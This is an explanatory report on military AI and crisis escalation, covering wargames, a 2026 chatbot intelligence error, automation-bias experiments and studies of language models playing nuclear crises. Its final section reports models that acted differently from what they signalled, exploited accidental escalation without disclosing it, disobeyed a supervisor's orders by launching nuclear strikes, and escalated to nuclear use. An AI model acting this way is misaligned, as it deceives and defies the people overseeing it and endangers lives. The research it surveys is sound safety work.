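The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, got calmer results. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* says researchers had studied the dangers of military AI only through literature reviews, scenarios and illustrative wargames, none of which tested anything. So in early 2023 CSIS ran two games as a randomised experiment with 29 players, each with at least ten years of experience in national security.

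The players led Green, a nuclear power whose ally Orange has a maritime dispute with Purple, another nuclear power. CSIS randomly divided them into two groups and gave both the same briefing, except that only one group learned how much AI Purple used in its armed forces and government. Purple's moves were scripted to escalate no matter what the players did.

In the first round, each player picked three responses to a crisis from 24 options ranging from diplomacy to military force. On average, the two groups chose equally forceful responses. Purple then fired 40 cruise missiles at Orange. Half got through, killing about 20 of Orange's soldiers and four Green advisers. In the third round, Purple attacked bases, satellites and early-warning radars across the region and threatened to use nuclear weapons.

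In the third round, those who knew about Purple's AI struck back with limited strikes, while those who didn't know chose a stronger conventional attack, which some of them called "escalating to de-escalate". The groups did not differ significantly in which parts of Purple's forces they wanted to attack, or in how likely they thought nuclear escalation was.

This difference suggests that uncertainty about a rival's machines, which is normal because armed forces keep their algorithms secret, could make people react more strongly to the rival's moves. But CSIS made six comparisons of this kind, and at the usual 5 percent threshold, six independent comparisons have a 26 percent chance of producing at least one significant result by luck alone. The 29 players were also too few to detect anything but a large effect, so the five comparisons that found no difference don't show that there was none.

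In their discussions, both groups of players looked for ways to slow the crisis and talk to Purple's leaders. Some wanted to disrupt the systems that helped Purple make decisions, to give people more time to respond. Others worried that cutting Purple's communications would leave its software working with outdated information and giving worse advice.

CSIS argues that AI is as likely to stabilise a crisis as to destabilise it. One reason it gives is that wars are rare, so software that learns from past data will usually predict that a rival's move does not mean war. This seems right for software that forecasts a government's actions, but it doesn't apply to a boat instructed to return fire, because the boat makes no forecast and only responds to what its sensors detect.

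The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. RAND let imagined machines make some of the moves, and the conflict escalated out of control. CSIS left every decision on Green's side to people, who had time to discuss it and mostly behaved sensibly. CSIS compared known AI with unknown AI, and says future games should include a rival with no AI. Neither study put two automated forces against each other, so neither tested whether a flash war can happen.

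### Flight times and political decisions

Most wars are far slower than a war in the model. Missiles and ships take time to arrive, governments meet before they escalate, and generals want to know what happened before they commit their forces. CSIS considers it unlikely that any senior leader would hand all decisions to an algorithm in a crisis.

The 2026 war between the United States and Iran suggests that fast targeting doesn't by itself produce fast escalation. According to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026), all parties used AI, and American forces hit more than 10,000 targets in the first four weeks. One military analysis called the cycle of finding and striking targets a "90-second war", repeated over several months. Individual attacks were extremely fast, but the larger decisions in the war remained political.

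AI can also give people more time. Horowitz points out in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that if software recognises a missile launch sooner, leaders have longer to think about their response.

The objection is strongest for forces hundreds of kilometres apart, but it fails even there if software responds to launches instead of hits. Suppose two fleets 200 km apart can detect each other's launches by aircraft or satellite, and each side's software answers a launch within three seconds. With a gain of 1.2, meaning each response is 1.2 times as large as the launch it answers, both fleets are firing salvos 100 times the size of the first in about 80 seconds. By then the first missile has flown less than 25 km. People would still have about ten minutes to destroy the missiles in flight, if the missiles have a self-destruct command.

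The objection also does little to rule out a short automatic clash that starts an ordinary war. Five minutes of shooting between uncrewed boats might sink a nearby frigate and kill 150 sailors. Governments would then have plenty of time to decide how to respond, but in both the RAND game and the one that Keating played, the crisis became much worse once people had died. AI Frontiers adds that leaders in a hurry tend to fix on the first ideas they hear. Kennedy's advisers proposed many of their most dangerous options early in the Cuban missile crisis, and had time to drop them.

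Good crisis management can't be taken for granted. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026) argues that the Cold War stayed cold because people succeeded in de-escalating its crises, not because the risk was low. It warns that autonomous weapons in a proxy war could hit a great power's forces by mistake, and that the resulting escalation could outpace diplomacy. It also says that AI may help leaders manage crises, and it expresses more confidence that the risk will rise than about how much.

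CNAS (2021) warned that combat too fast for people to follow could make a war much more difficult to end. One reason is that an order to cease fire has to reach the weapons. Armies want drones that keep fighting when an enemy jams the radio link, but such a drone will also keep fighting if its own side tries to recall it while the link is jammed. The other side could see a few late attacks after a ceasefire as a betrayal and start shooting again.

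### Has a flash war ever happened?

No flash war is known to have happened, and the closest real events each lacked an essential part. In 2003, Patriot batteries made fast, deadly mistakes when they shot down friendly aircraft, but nobody fired back. The trading programs in the 2010 stock market crash reacted to one another, but no weapons were involved. In the 2026 war with Iran, both sides used AI to find targets, but people decided how far to escalate.

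A flash war requires two hostile forces that are both permitted to answer attacks automatically, and there is no public evidence that two such forces have ever met. The automatic air defences in service shoot at incoming missiles rather than at whoever launched them. In Ukraine, autonomous drones attack targets but don't return fire. Two computer networks might have exchanged small automatic attacks without anyone publicising it.

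The absence of a flash war so far is therefore only weak evidence that one is unlikely. The evidence would be much stronger if rival forces with automatic permission to return fire had operated near each other for years without an escalating exchange of fire.

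## AI in intelligence and command when a person still approves

### What software settles before a person signs

Much of the AI that armed forces are buying only informs human decisions and cannot fire weapons. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a memo from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), describes decision-support systems as tools that process large volumes of data and generate recommendations for military decision-makers at every level of command. It warns that they can lead to misidentified targets or unintended escalation even when a human formally remains in control.

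Even when an officer must approve a military response, software can determine what the officer knows, what the alternatives are and how long there is to think. Suppose an intelligence centre receives 10,000 reports a day, and its software shows the duty officer the 20 that it ranks as most urgent. The officer doesn't see the other 9,980, including any that contradict the 20. For the most serious report, the software offers three responses, all involving force, because its designers didn't include waiting as an option. A countdown on the screen gives the officer 12 minutes to choose a response and sign before the target moves out of reach.

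*Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2025), a brief from the Canadian think tank CIGI, calls this kind of arrangement "distributed agency" because the person and the machine share in making the choice. The person's share varies, and in this example it would grow if the officer could search the other 9,980 reports or had an hour instead of 12 minutes.

How much protection human approval adds depends on how often the person rejects the software's wrong targets. If the software is wrong about 5 percent of the targets it proposes, and a person with separate sources approves one in ten of those wrong targets, then 0.5 percent of all proposals end in a wrong attack. A person who sees only the software's own summary might approve nine in ten, which would raise the figure to 4.5 percent, nine times as high, even though a person approves every attack in both cases.

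### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, a chatbot's error almost led American troops to board a Chinese ship in the Middle East. Lillis and Cohen (2026) reported the episode for CNN that September in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, citing four anonymous sources.

According to *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026), an analyst at a US special operations command asked a chatbot about intelligence on a Chinese ship's cargo list. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and wrongly concluded that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI again to turn this answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

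Commanders began preparing to intercept the ship. In the CNN account quoted in Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), two of the four sources said that armed personnel were getting ready to board. One of those two and another source said that military planes were in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials looked more closely at the report, learned that the analyst had produced it with AI, found the chatbot's mistake, and called off the boarding.

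One source called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war." The claim about war is a judgement about what China would have done, and there are reasons to doubt it. In 1993, American intelligence wrongly concluded that the Chinese container ship *Yinhe* was carrying ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. American warships followed it for weeks, an inspection found nothing, and China protested but did not fight. An armed boarding during a war would have been more dangerous, especially if the crew had resisted or somebody had died.

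CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, and the Pentagon did not respond to its questions. CNN also could not establish whether the chatbot was a commercial product or a government system, according to *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. It is unclear how senior the officers who approved the preparations were, or whether they knew that AI had helped to write the report.

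The chatbot's error was the least surprising failure, since chatbots are known to make things up. The analyst did not notice the error and passed it on. The second use of AI probably made matters worse, because it put an unchecked answer in the familiar format of ordinary intelligence, and readers expect the sources behind such intelligence to have been weighed already. Commanders then sent up aircraft before anyone had compared the claim with the original data.

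Officials caught the error because a boarding takes time to prepare and people with the authority to stop it went back to the evidence. The most important gap in the story is what prompted them to do so. If officials always re-examine the intelligence before a boarding, they would probably catch most such errors, though very late. If one of them just happened to be suspicious, the next false report could go unnoticed. CNN's sources said similar errors had happened before, according to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*. Schuler adds that different parts of the military use different AI systems and have no single standard for verifying what they produce.

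Such a report needs checking even if the chatbot is usually right. Suppose one ship in 10,000 carries nuclear components, and a chatbot wrongly reports them on one harmless ship in 1,000. If analysts asked about 10,000 ships, they would get one correct alarm and about ten false ones, so an alarm would be right only 9 percent of the time. An alarm would be more likely to be right if analysts already had good reason to suspect the ship.

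In September three Democratic senators, Mark Warner, Jack Reed and Chris Coons, asked for inspectors general to investigate the episode and look for failures the military had not disclosed. IANS's *Senators seek probe of US military AI failures* (2026) points out that the material the senators released does not independently establish what happened. The senators were especially worried about AI errors in intelligence that could prompt an attack on "a nuclear-armed adversary". They also criticised the Pentagon's AI strategy for treating oversight as an obstacle.

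The boarding would have been a deliberate act that followed from a plain error, after an analyst had in practice delegated the analysis to a chatbot. It would not have been a flash war, since people gave every order and had time to reconsider.

### How readily people follow a machine's advice

The analyst's mistake looks like automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Researchers have tried to measure how common this is, since one anecdote can't show that.

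In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) asked roughly 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, to decide whether a partly or entirely obscured aircraft belonged to their own country or an adversary. Participants had seven or ten seconds to answer. In most rounds they then received advice from either a human analyst or an AI algorithm and could change their answer. The instructions described the adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing. Horowitz and Kahn randomised whether the advice was right.

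Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds in which they got advice, but this understates how persuasive the advice was. The advice was right in a random half of the rounds, so it should have contradicted the participant's first answer about half the time. If people rarely changed an answer that the advice had confirmed, they must have changed about 46 percent of the answers it contradicted.

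How often people changed their answer after advice from an AI depended on what they already knew about AI.

| Background in AI | Lowest level | Peak, in between | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity | 19% | 29% | 22% |
| Knowledge | 22% | 25% | 16% |
| Experience | 20% | 25% | 18% |
| Combined index | 20% | 25% | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn's explanation for this pattern is that people who know nothing about AI are wary of it, people who know a little trust it too much, and people who know more become careful again. The numbers fit that theory but don't prove it, because the 29 percent includes good changes, made when the advice was right, as well as bad ones.

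When the instructions described the adviser as well tested, participants deferred more often to the human analyst than to the algorithm. They deferred more often to the algorithm only when the adviser was described as still in training. They also changed their answers more often on harder images, and less often if they had done well in the practice rounds.

If the theory is right, the riskiest time is soon after an organisation gives AI to everyone. The Pentagon is now doing this through GenAI.mil, and many users will go from no familiarity with these tools to a little.

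In a much smaller experiment, an undergraduate researcher used a survey to put 113 people in a position like that of Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer who correctly judged a 1983 nuclear alarm to be false. Participants went through five imaginary crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 warning indicators. They had one minute and 45 seconds per crisis to estimate the chance of a North Korean nuclear launch and decide whether to strike first.

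One group had only the indicators. The other two also saw a risk assessment that they were told came from an AI model with military training, but the researcher had written it for the experiment. After each of the first four crises, participants learned whether North Korea had launched. Of the two groups with assessments, one saw reliable ratings in all four crises, while the other saw one obvious mistake, in which a calm situation was rated as very dangerous.

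In the fifth crisis the indicators looked fairly harmless, but the AI put the chance of a launch at 67 percent and recommended a pre-emptive strike.

| Group | Launched a nuclear strike in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI | 8.8% |
| AI that had always been reliable | 31.4% |
| AI that had failed once | 9.1% |

The AI had used the same 25 indicators that participants could read, so it had no secret information that might have justified deferring to it. But the percentages represent only 3 of 34 people, 11 of 35 and 4 of 44, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger than a threefold increase. About two thirds of the participants said they had no significant relevant expertise, and a survey couldn't put them under the pressure of a real nuclear decision. No group got the same bad advice from a human expert, and given how Horowitz and Kahn's participants treated human analysts, a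 confident general might have been just as persuasive.

The result from the group that had seen the AI fail is the most useful for anyone who trains officers, because a single staged failure seems to have removed the bias. But it is unclear whether the failure made people better judges or just made them ignore the AI. The fifth crisis couldn't show which, because the AI was wrong in it. An officer who had learned to disregard every warning would also have passed that test, but would miss a real attack.

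Real systems seldom fail so obviously in their first few uses. *From Reliability to Fit*, an article published by the US Army War College, cites an argument by John Zerilli and colleagues that AI can be most dangerous when it is most reliable. Supervisors' attention wanes, as John Hawley warned about Patriot, and they lose the skills they need to notice an error.

The argument is only partly right. Suppose software makes 100 errors in 10,000 decisions and alert supervisors catch 80 of them, so 20 get through. A better version makes 10 errors in the same number of decisions, but its bored supervisors catch only one in 20, so nine or ten get through. The better version is safer per decision. It becomes more dangerous overall if its good record leads commanders to use it for three times as many decisions, because then about 28 errors get through. Commanders may also trust it with decisions in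 which a single error could start a war.

### Targeting in Gaza and Iran

Laboratory tasks leave out the wartime pressure to find more targets. One of the few published figures on how long people check targets under that pressure comes from Gaza. According to *The Autonomous Conductor?*, by the Canadian peace-research institute Project Ploughshares, some decisions reportedly took as little as 20 seconds, and people only confirmed that the target was male. This account comes from anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who spoke to journalists in 2024. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants and said that its analysts examine each target independently.

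If the officers' account is accurate, the check could catch only one kind of mistake, which is marking a woman as a militant. Suppose the software wrongly marks 100 civilians as militants and 95 of them are men. A reviewer who confirms each person's sex without error will still approve 95 wrong targets. Giving the reviewer 20 minutes instead of 20 seconds would not help much without evidence about what each man had done.

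An approval also means little if the person can't refuse. The rules might let an officer reject any target but require the officer to justify every rejection to a superior who wants more targets. Public accounts of Gaza give much more detail about speed than about how often officers rejected a target or what happened when they did.

The US military used AI on a large scale to select targets in the 2026 war with Iran. Earlier reports cited in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* described this as the first such use. American forces hit about 360 targets a day in the first four weeks, but that number alone doesn't show how carefully they checked each one. Ten teams working 12 hours a day would have had 20 minutes per target, while 100 teams would have had more than three hours. The public doesn't know how many people did this work or how many of the targets they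 had prepared before the war.

The worst known mistake of the war was a missile strike in late February on a school in the Iranian city of Minab, next to a Revolutionary Guards compound. The Decoder gives an estimate of 120 children killed. The Jerusalem Post reported that Iranian officials put the toll at more than 175 children and teachers.

In a July letter, members of the U.S. Senate (2026) cited press reports about the military's investigation. According to those reports, an analyst had noted as early as 2019 that the site seemed to have changed from a naval facility into a school. But the analyst entered the note in a software tool that wasn't connected to the database the military uses to develop targets, so the people planning the strike apparently never saw it.

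Warner, Reed and Coons describe this as a case of an AI targeting platform relying on outdated geographical data. That may be true, but planners without AI could have made the same mistake with the same database. AI could have contributed by increasing the pace. A planner who has to approve dozens of targets a day, rather than a few, probably doesn't have time to call a colleague who knows the area. Nobody has shown that this happened in Minab.

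### When nobody down the line can refuse

A false report may do little harm if someone further down the chain of command doubts the resulting order. In *Single points of failure in military AI command*, written for the research organisation Forethought, Torges (2026) argues that AI could remove such people from the chain.

Torges describes an army as a network that turns broad orders into detailed ones. "Take and hold this island" becomes thousands of instructions, such as to steer a ship to certain coordinates or fire at a particular target. The system works only if subordinates nearly always obey, but they have a little room for judgement. They can point out that an order doesn't fit what they see on the ground, carry out a reckless command slowly, or refuse one that is plainly illegal.

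Machines are already replacing the people at the bottom of this network. In the US Air Force's Collaborative Combat Aircraft programme, one crewed aircraft directs several autonomous drones in place of human wingmen, who could have hesitated. The next step is a lead drone that receives an order such as "suppress the air defences in that sector" and divides the work among a swarm. Torges thinks this could continue upwards until one person commands an entirely automated force, with nobody below to resist a bad order.

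Suppose an order passes through five officers, and each has a 20 percent chance of stopping it if it is badly mistaken. The chance that at least one of them does is 67 percent. If software replaces three of them and always obeys, the chance falls to 36 percent. With all five gone it is zero, even if the software never malfunctions. (The real loss is probably smaller, because officers who have all read the same false report are likely to make the same mistake.)

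Torges is mainly concerned with hackers who seize control of the force, insiders who use it for a coup, and AI systems that make catastrophic mistakes or pursue aims of their own. An honest commander who believes a false report could do similar damage with a force of obedient machines. Their obedience would add to the danger because nobody between the commander and the weapons would ask where the report came from.

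It is unclear how much protection soldiers provide against illegal orders. At My Lai in 1968, American troops killed hundreds of Vietnamese civilians, and most of those told to take part obeyed. The helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between the soldiers and a group of villagers and got the villagers out. My Lai could be evidence that refusal is too rare to rely on, or that even one person who refuses can save lives. Machines don't kill out of rage or revenge, and their designers could program them to reject some illegal orders more consistently than frightened soldiers would.

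But when refusal is programmed, drones with the same software will tend to either all reject a doubtful order or all carry it out.

Torges proposes three kinds of safeguard, borrowed from the way nuclear states protect their arsenals.

- Integrity of command makes sure that the force acts only on genuine orders, for example by authenticating each order cryptographically.
- Containment limits how much of the force any one commander or computer can reach, and avoids giving all the parts the same weakness.
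- Soundness of command checks the orders themselves. It might require two people to agree before the force can act, or let machines lower down refuse orders on narrow grounds such as illegality.

These safeguards would have differed in their effect on an honest mistake like the one about the Chinese ship. Authentication would have done nothing, because the orders to prepare were genuine. Containment could have limited how many forces took part, but boarding a single ship needs only a few. A machine that refused illegal orders might well have gone ahead, since the mission would have looked legitimate to anyone who believed the report. Only a second person's approval could have stopped the boarding, and only if that person had checked the original data, because a second general reading the same polished summary would have added little protection.

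Commanders have the least reason to adopt this safeguard. Torges points out that authentication and containment protect a commander's control of the force, while soundness of command restricts that control and usually needs the commander's agreement. The safeguard also takes time, which competing militaries are trying to save. A state that fears falling behind is therefore likely to secure its automated force well against hackers but leave it poorly protected from the state's own mistakes.

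### When better information could slow a crisis

People misjudged crises long before they had AI. In 1988 the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. The ship's computer system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but crew members told their captain that it was descending towards them. Their mistake was more likely due to stress than to algorithm aversion, the psychologists' term for disregarding a machine that is more reliable than one's own judgement. But the result was similar, and an officer who had relied on the computer's data might have saved the airliner.

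Decision support could also have prevented the strike in Minab. The Decoder reports that AI is supposed to close the gaps that the investigation found. A program that searched every intelligence system for remarks about a proposed target would have had a good chance of finding the 2019 note and showing it to the planners. No human team could do this by hand for 360 targets a day. If the analyst had asked, the same kind of chatbot that misread the Chinese ship's manifest could have listed reasons to doubt its own conclusion, though the analyst would still have needed to check them.

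Faster analysis can also give leaders more time to deliberate. If they have to respond to an incident within eight hours, and software cuts the analysis from six hours to one, they have seven hours left instead of two. *AI Automated Systems and Resort to Force Decision Making* (2025), a policy report from the Australian National University, leaves open whether AI will degrade or enhance strategic decisions. It warns that automation bias can make leaders less likely to use or maintain their own expertise.

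The extra five hours from faster analysis help only if leaders use them to think. A commander who expects the enemy to act within two hours will use the faster analysis to act first, and in a race for speed both sides may give up the time it saves. Decision support should therefore do most to calm a crisis where a government feels secure enough to wait.

How a system reports uncertainty also matters. Suppose its designers consider a missed attack 100 times as bad as a false alarm. They should then set it to raise an alarm whenever the chance of an attack exceeds about 1 percent, the point at which the expected harm from staying silent equals that from a false alarm. Many of its alarms will be false by design. This is safe if the screen shows the 1 percent chance and the evidence behind it, so that the officer first tries to find out more. The danger arises if the software, or a second program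 that tidies up the report, turns that 1 percent into a confident statement that an attack is under way.

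## How language models behave in simulated crises

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, are trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text. In *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models*, Elbaum and Panter (2025) write that the US government already uses such models to plan for scenarios and suggest courses of action. Several teams have therefore had language models run or advise imaginary states to see what the models do in a crisis.

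### How such an experiment works

Researchers write a scenario, such as a border dispute between two nuclear powers, and give the model a description of the country it represents, the situation and a list of possible actions. The model picks from the list, a program works out the consequences, and the model gets an updated description and picks again. Researchers repeat the simulation because a model can answer the same question differently each time.

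*Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) introduced a design that many later studies build on. One model played all eight countries in a game that lasted 14 simulated days. Each country chose from 27 actions scored for escalation, from −2 for actions such as opening peace talks to 60 for a nuclear attack. The team ran each simulation ten times.

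The designers assigned the scores using their own judgement. Thirty 2-point actions would add up to the same total as one nuclear attack, so an average can't distinguish a country that takes many minor hostile actions from one that uses nuclear weapons. Counting nuclear attacks separately helps.

Rivera's team also used a language model as the referee that described the consequences of each day's moves. If the referee describes a routine patrol as a provocation, the simulated countries will respond as if it were one. The position paper *AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* (2026) lists escalation through the referee as one of five ways such games can fail.

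### The studies of 2024

All five models that Rivera and colleagues tested, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons. The worst escalation came from a version of GPT-4 that had not had the usual training on people's ratings of its answers.

In the same year, Lamparth and colleagues compared language models with national-security experts in a wargame about a crisis between the United States and China. The game had no nuclear options. According to the summary in *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026), the models could be more aggressive than the experts, and their responses shifted when the scenario changed. The comparison with humans is valuable because most later studies lack one.

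These models are now obsolete, but newer ones did not obviously do better. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues of 12 later models, in which stronger reasoning did not reduce the danger. Some of those models disobeyed their supervisor's orders by launching nuclear strikes, whereas the experiments below mostly concern models that followed their instructions in the game.

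### Payne's 21 nuclear crises

In the most detailed experiment, *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed states loosely modelled on the Cold War superpowers. One state, Alpha, had more warheads (1,944 to 347), and the other, Beta, had more army divisions (140 to 16). Each pair of models played six games and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

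In each turn, both models assessed the situation and predicted the opponent's next move. Each then announced what it intended to do (its signal) and separately chose what it would actually do (its action). Both sides moved at the same time.

There were 30 possible actions, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. Payne gave each one a value that wasn't shown to the models. A full conventional assault was worth 80, a limited nuclear strike 450 and all-out nuclear war 1,000. The side whose action had the higher value gained territory in proportion to the difference, and a lead of 5 points won the game.

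Claude's actions roughly matched its signals in 72 percent of its turns, GPT-5.2's in 75 percent, and Gemini's in only half. Claude's signals were mostly reliable when little was at stake, but at higher levels of escalation, it went further than announced in 60 to 70 percent of cases.

The table shows how many of its 14 games each model took to a given level or beyond.

| Highest level reached, at least | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
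|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear signalling, such as an alert | 100% | 100% | 93% |
| Limited nuclear use | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Nuclear threat against cities | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| All-out nuclear war | 0% | 7% | 14% |

In 20 of the 21 games, or 95 percent, at least one side reached the level of limited nuclear use. The exception was GPT-5.2's game against itself. The university's press release, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), refers to nuclear threats instead of nuclear use. The confusion arises partly because the escalation ladder ranks threats against cities above a limited nuclear strike, so a count of everything from limited use upwards can include a side that only made threats. Payne mentions three cases of such threats before anyone had used a nuclear weapon.

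Threats and strikes rarely made the other side back down. Opponents de-escalated after 25 percent of all nuclear-level actions, counting alerts and everything above them. They did so after either 18 or 14 percent of actions at the level of limited nuclear use or above (Payne gives both figures).

Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, and no model chose one. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis, which happened 45 times. Payne finds this puzzling and suggests that training may have made models unable to concede. A simpler explanation is that the rules penalized concessions. A side that conceded lost territory unless its opponent conceded more, and the game had no negotiated settlement like the one that ended the Cuban missile crisis.

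### What deadlines did

Nine of Payne's games had no deadline other than a 40-turn limit. The other 12 had deadlines of 12 to 20 turns, and whoever held more territory at the deadline won.

GPT-5.2 behaved very differently when a game had a deadline. Without one, it reached the level of limited nuclear use in only one of six games and lost all four that it played against other models. With a deadline, it reached that level in all eight of its games and won six. Its reasoning on the last turn of one game was that nuclear use was extremely dangerous but "the alternative is certain strategic defeat." Claude won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one. It had treated GPT-5.2's earlier restraint as weakness and had not predicted that the restraint would end.

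GPT-5.2 would have looked very cautious in a safety test without a deadline, which is a good reason to test models under time pressure. But Payne acknowledges that he can't attribute the whole change to the deadline, because the games with deadlines also used different scenarios. In one, the enemy was about to launch a massive nuclear attack, and the model was told that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, it was told that defeat would mean the execution or imprisonment of the leadership. Running the same scenario with and without a deadline would separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario.

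### What happened after an accident

Payne also built accidents into the game. Whenever a model chose nuclear signalling or anything higher, the program had a 5 to 15 percent chance of replacing that action with another, one to three steps more escalatory. The program told the model whose action had changed that this was an accident, but showed its opponent only the resulting action.

Accidents occurred in 18 of the 21 games. The instructions prompted models to consider telling the other side about them, but none did. Some tried to take advantage of them instead. Gemini, for example, reasoned that an accident had made it look more reckless than it was, which would help it keep the territory it had gained. Opponents treated the accidents as deliberate and took them as evidence of bad character.

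Accidental escalation could lead to a wider war in this way even if each side had a capable adviser. Still, the opponents had little reason to suspect an accident, since models often deliberately did more than they had signaled. Real governments would also have other sources of information and could ask whether the escalation was an accident.

All-out nuclear war broke out three times. Gemini chose it once, on the fourth turn of the game about an imminent enemy attack. The other two wars started by accident, once when GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning and once when it had chosen nuclear strikes that it described as "strictly limited to military targets".

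The ladder made these disasters more likely. It had no step between a final warning and all-out war, so any accident at that point meant all-out war. Real warnings can go wrong in many ways without anyone launching a missile. The two cases therefore illustrate why it is dangerous to go near the top of the ladder, but they can't be used to estimate how often real accidents would have the same result.

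### 380,000 answers about nuclear policy

Twenty-one games are too few to measure how a model usually behaves. Jensen and colleagues, from CSIS and the company Scale AI, collected far more answers by asking models standalone questions instead of having them play games. Experts in international relations wrote 151 short scenarios, 76 of them about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons. The team turned these into 9,514 prompts by changing which country the model advised and adding sentences that raised the pressure. Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

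In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend no escalation, a threat or use of conventional force, or a threat or use of nuclear force. The share of answers that chose a nuclear option ranged from 8 percent for ERNIE to 23 percent for GLM, both Chinese models. Nearly all of these answers recommended a threat. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended using nuclear weapons, and no other model did so in more than 2 percent of its answers.

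The models were also inconsistent. All five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. On 24 percent of the prompts, a model chose a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others.

An officer who asks a model only once may not see how much its advice varies. If the model recommends a nuclear threat one time in five, asking once will usually not produce that recommendation, but asking five times will produce it at least once 67 percent of the time. An officer who already favours a threat can therefore keep asking until the model recommends one.

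A model can be consistent without being restrained, though. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave five identical answers to 72 percent of the escalation prompts, more than any other model. It recommended no escalation more often than any other model, but it also recommended nuclear use more often, in 1.9 percent of its answers.

A model's behaviour in a crisis is also a poor predictor of its other advice. Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios, yet it rejected arms-control agreements more often than five of the seven other models. When a state without nuclear weapons asked whether to build them, every model advised against it at least 99 percent of the time.

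### Can users make a model calmer?

Elbaum and Panter think the alarm about escalation is overstated, because users can do a lot to limit escalation without technical skill. They repeated Rivera's game from a neutral starting situation, using a small model with little safety training from the French company Mistral. They then tried two remedies.

The first was to lower the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's answers are. The second was to add fewer than 50 words to instructions of about 1,800 words.

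| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to weigh goals against the risk of a bad reaction | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to think about ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Without any changes, each country took 0.08 nuclear actions per game on average, or about six across eight countries and ten games. With the instruction to think about de-escalation, they took none.

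These are large effects for so little effort, but they come from a single small model. Lowering the temperature can also make attacks more frequent, because at a temperature near zero a model almost always picks its likeliest option. A model that would otherwise attack 40 percent of the time and act peacefully the rest will almost never attack, but one that would otherwise attack 60 percent of the time will almost always do so.

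The study also didn't measure whether the countries achieved their goals, so a model that gave in to every demand would get an excellent score. A general who noticed this would probably remove the calming instruction.

### Why the results differ so much

GPT-5.2 took part in three of these experiments, with very different results. The third, *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026), used a much simpler game.

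| Experiment | GPT-5.2's task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Advise a state, with five options | Nuclear use in under 2% of escalation answers |
| Payne, no deadline | Lead a state for up to 40 turns | Limited nuclear use or higher in 17% of games |
| Payne, with a deadline | Lead a state for 12 to 20 turns | Limited nuclear use or higher in 100% of games |
| Touchent | Advise a state that expects to win | Nuclear launch in 100% of answers in English |

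The percentages aren't directly comparable, because a model has many chances to use a nuclear weapon in a long game but only one in a single question. But Touchent's result and that of Jensen and colleagues both come from single questions, so this can't explain why they are so far apart.

The rules are probably the main reason. In Touchent's game, only the model's own side has nuclear weapons, the other side cannot retaliate, and a launch in the final round guarantees victory. The instructions say that the leadership expects to win and do not mention civilians. GPT-5.2 launched even when its side was certain to win anyway. Claude Opus 4.6 never launched in that situation, but it did in 90 percent of the English runs it would otherwise have lost.

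League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, changed the objective in one game. Two nuclear powers had a border dispute, and the models could set their own goals and make any move they could describe. The models avoided war, and did so again when one side received new tactical nuclear weapons. But when League and Dawson told that side to resolve the dispute on its own terms, the game turned nuclear. They ran each version only a few times and say that so few runs can't settle the cause.

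*I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) gives a different explanation, which League and Dawson quote. Models learn from text that is full of deterrence theory and coercive strategy but contains much less about how to calm a crisis.

Touchent's main finding somewhat supports this. Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched needlessly in 40 percent of runs in English but in none in Japanese, under the same rules. When Touchent kept the prompt in English and only told the model to reason in Japanese instead of English, launches fell from 93 to 37 percent of runs. This may be because Japanese writing about nuclear weapons contains more about their victims, though Touchent couldn't inspect the training data. Language made little difference to GPT-5.2 and four other models, which launched in most runs. The two explanations are compatible, since a goal of winning makes a model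 more likely to escalate and its training affects how much more likely.

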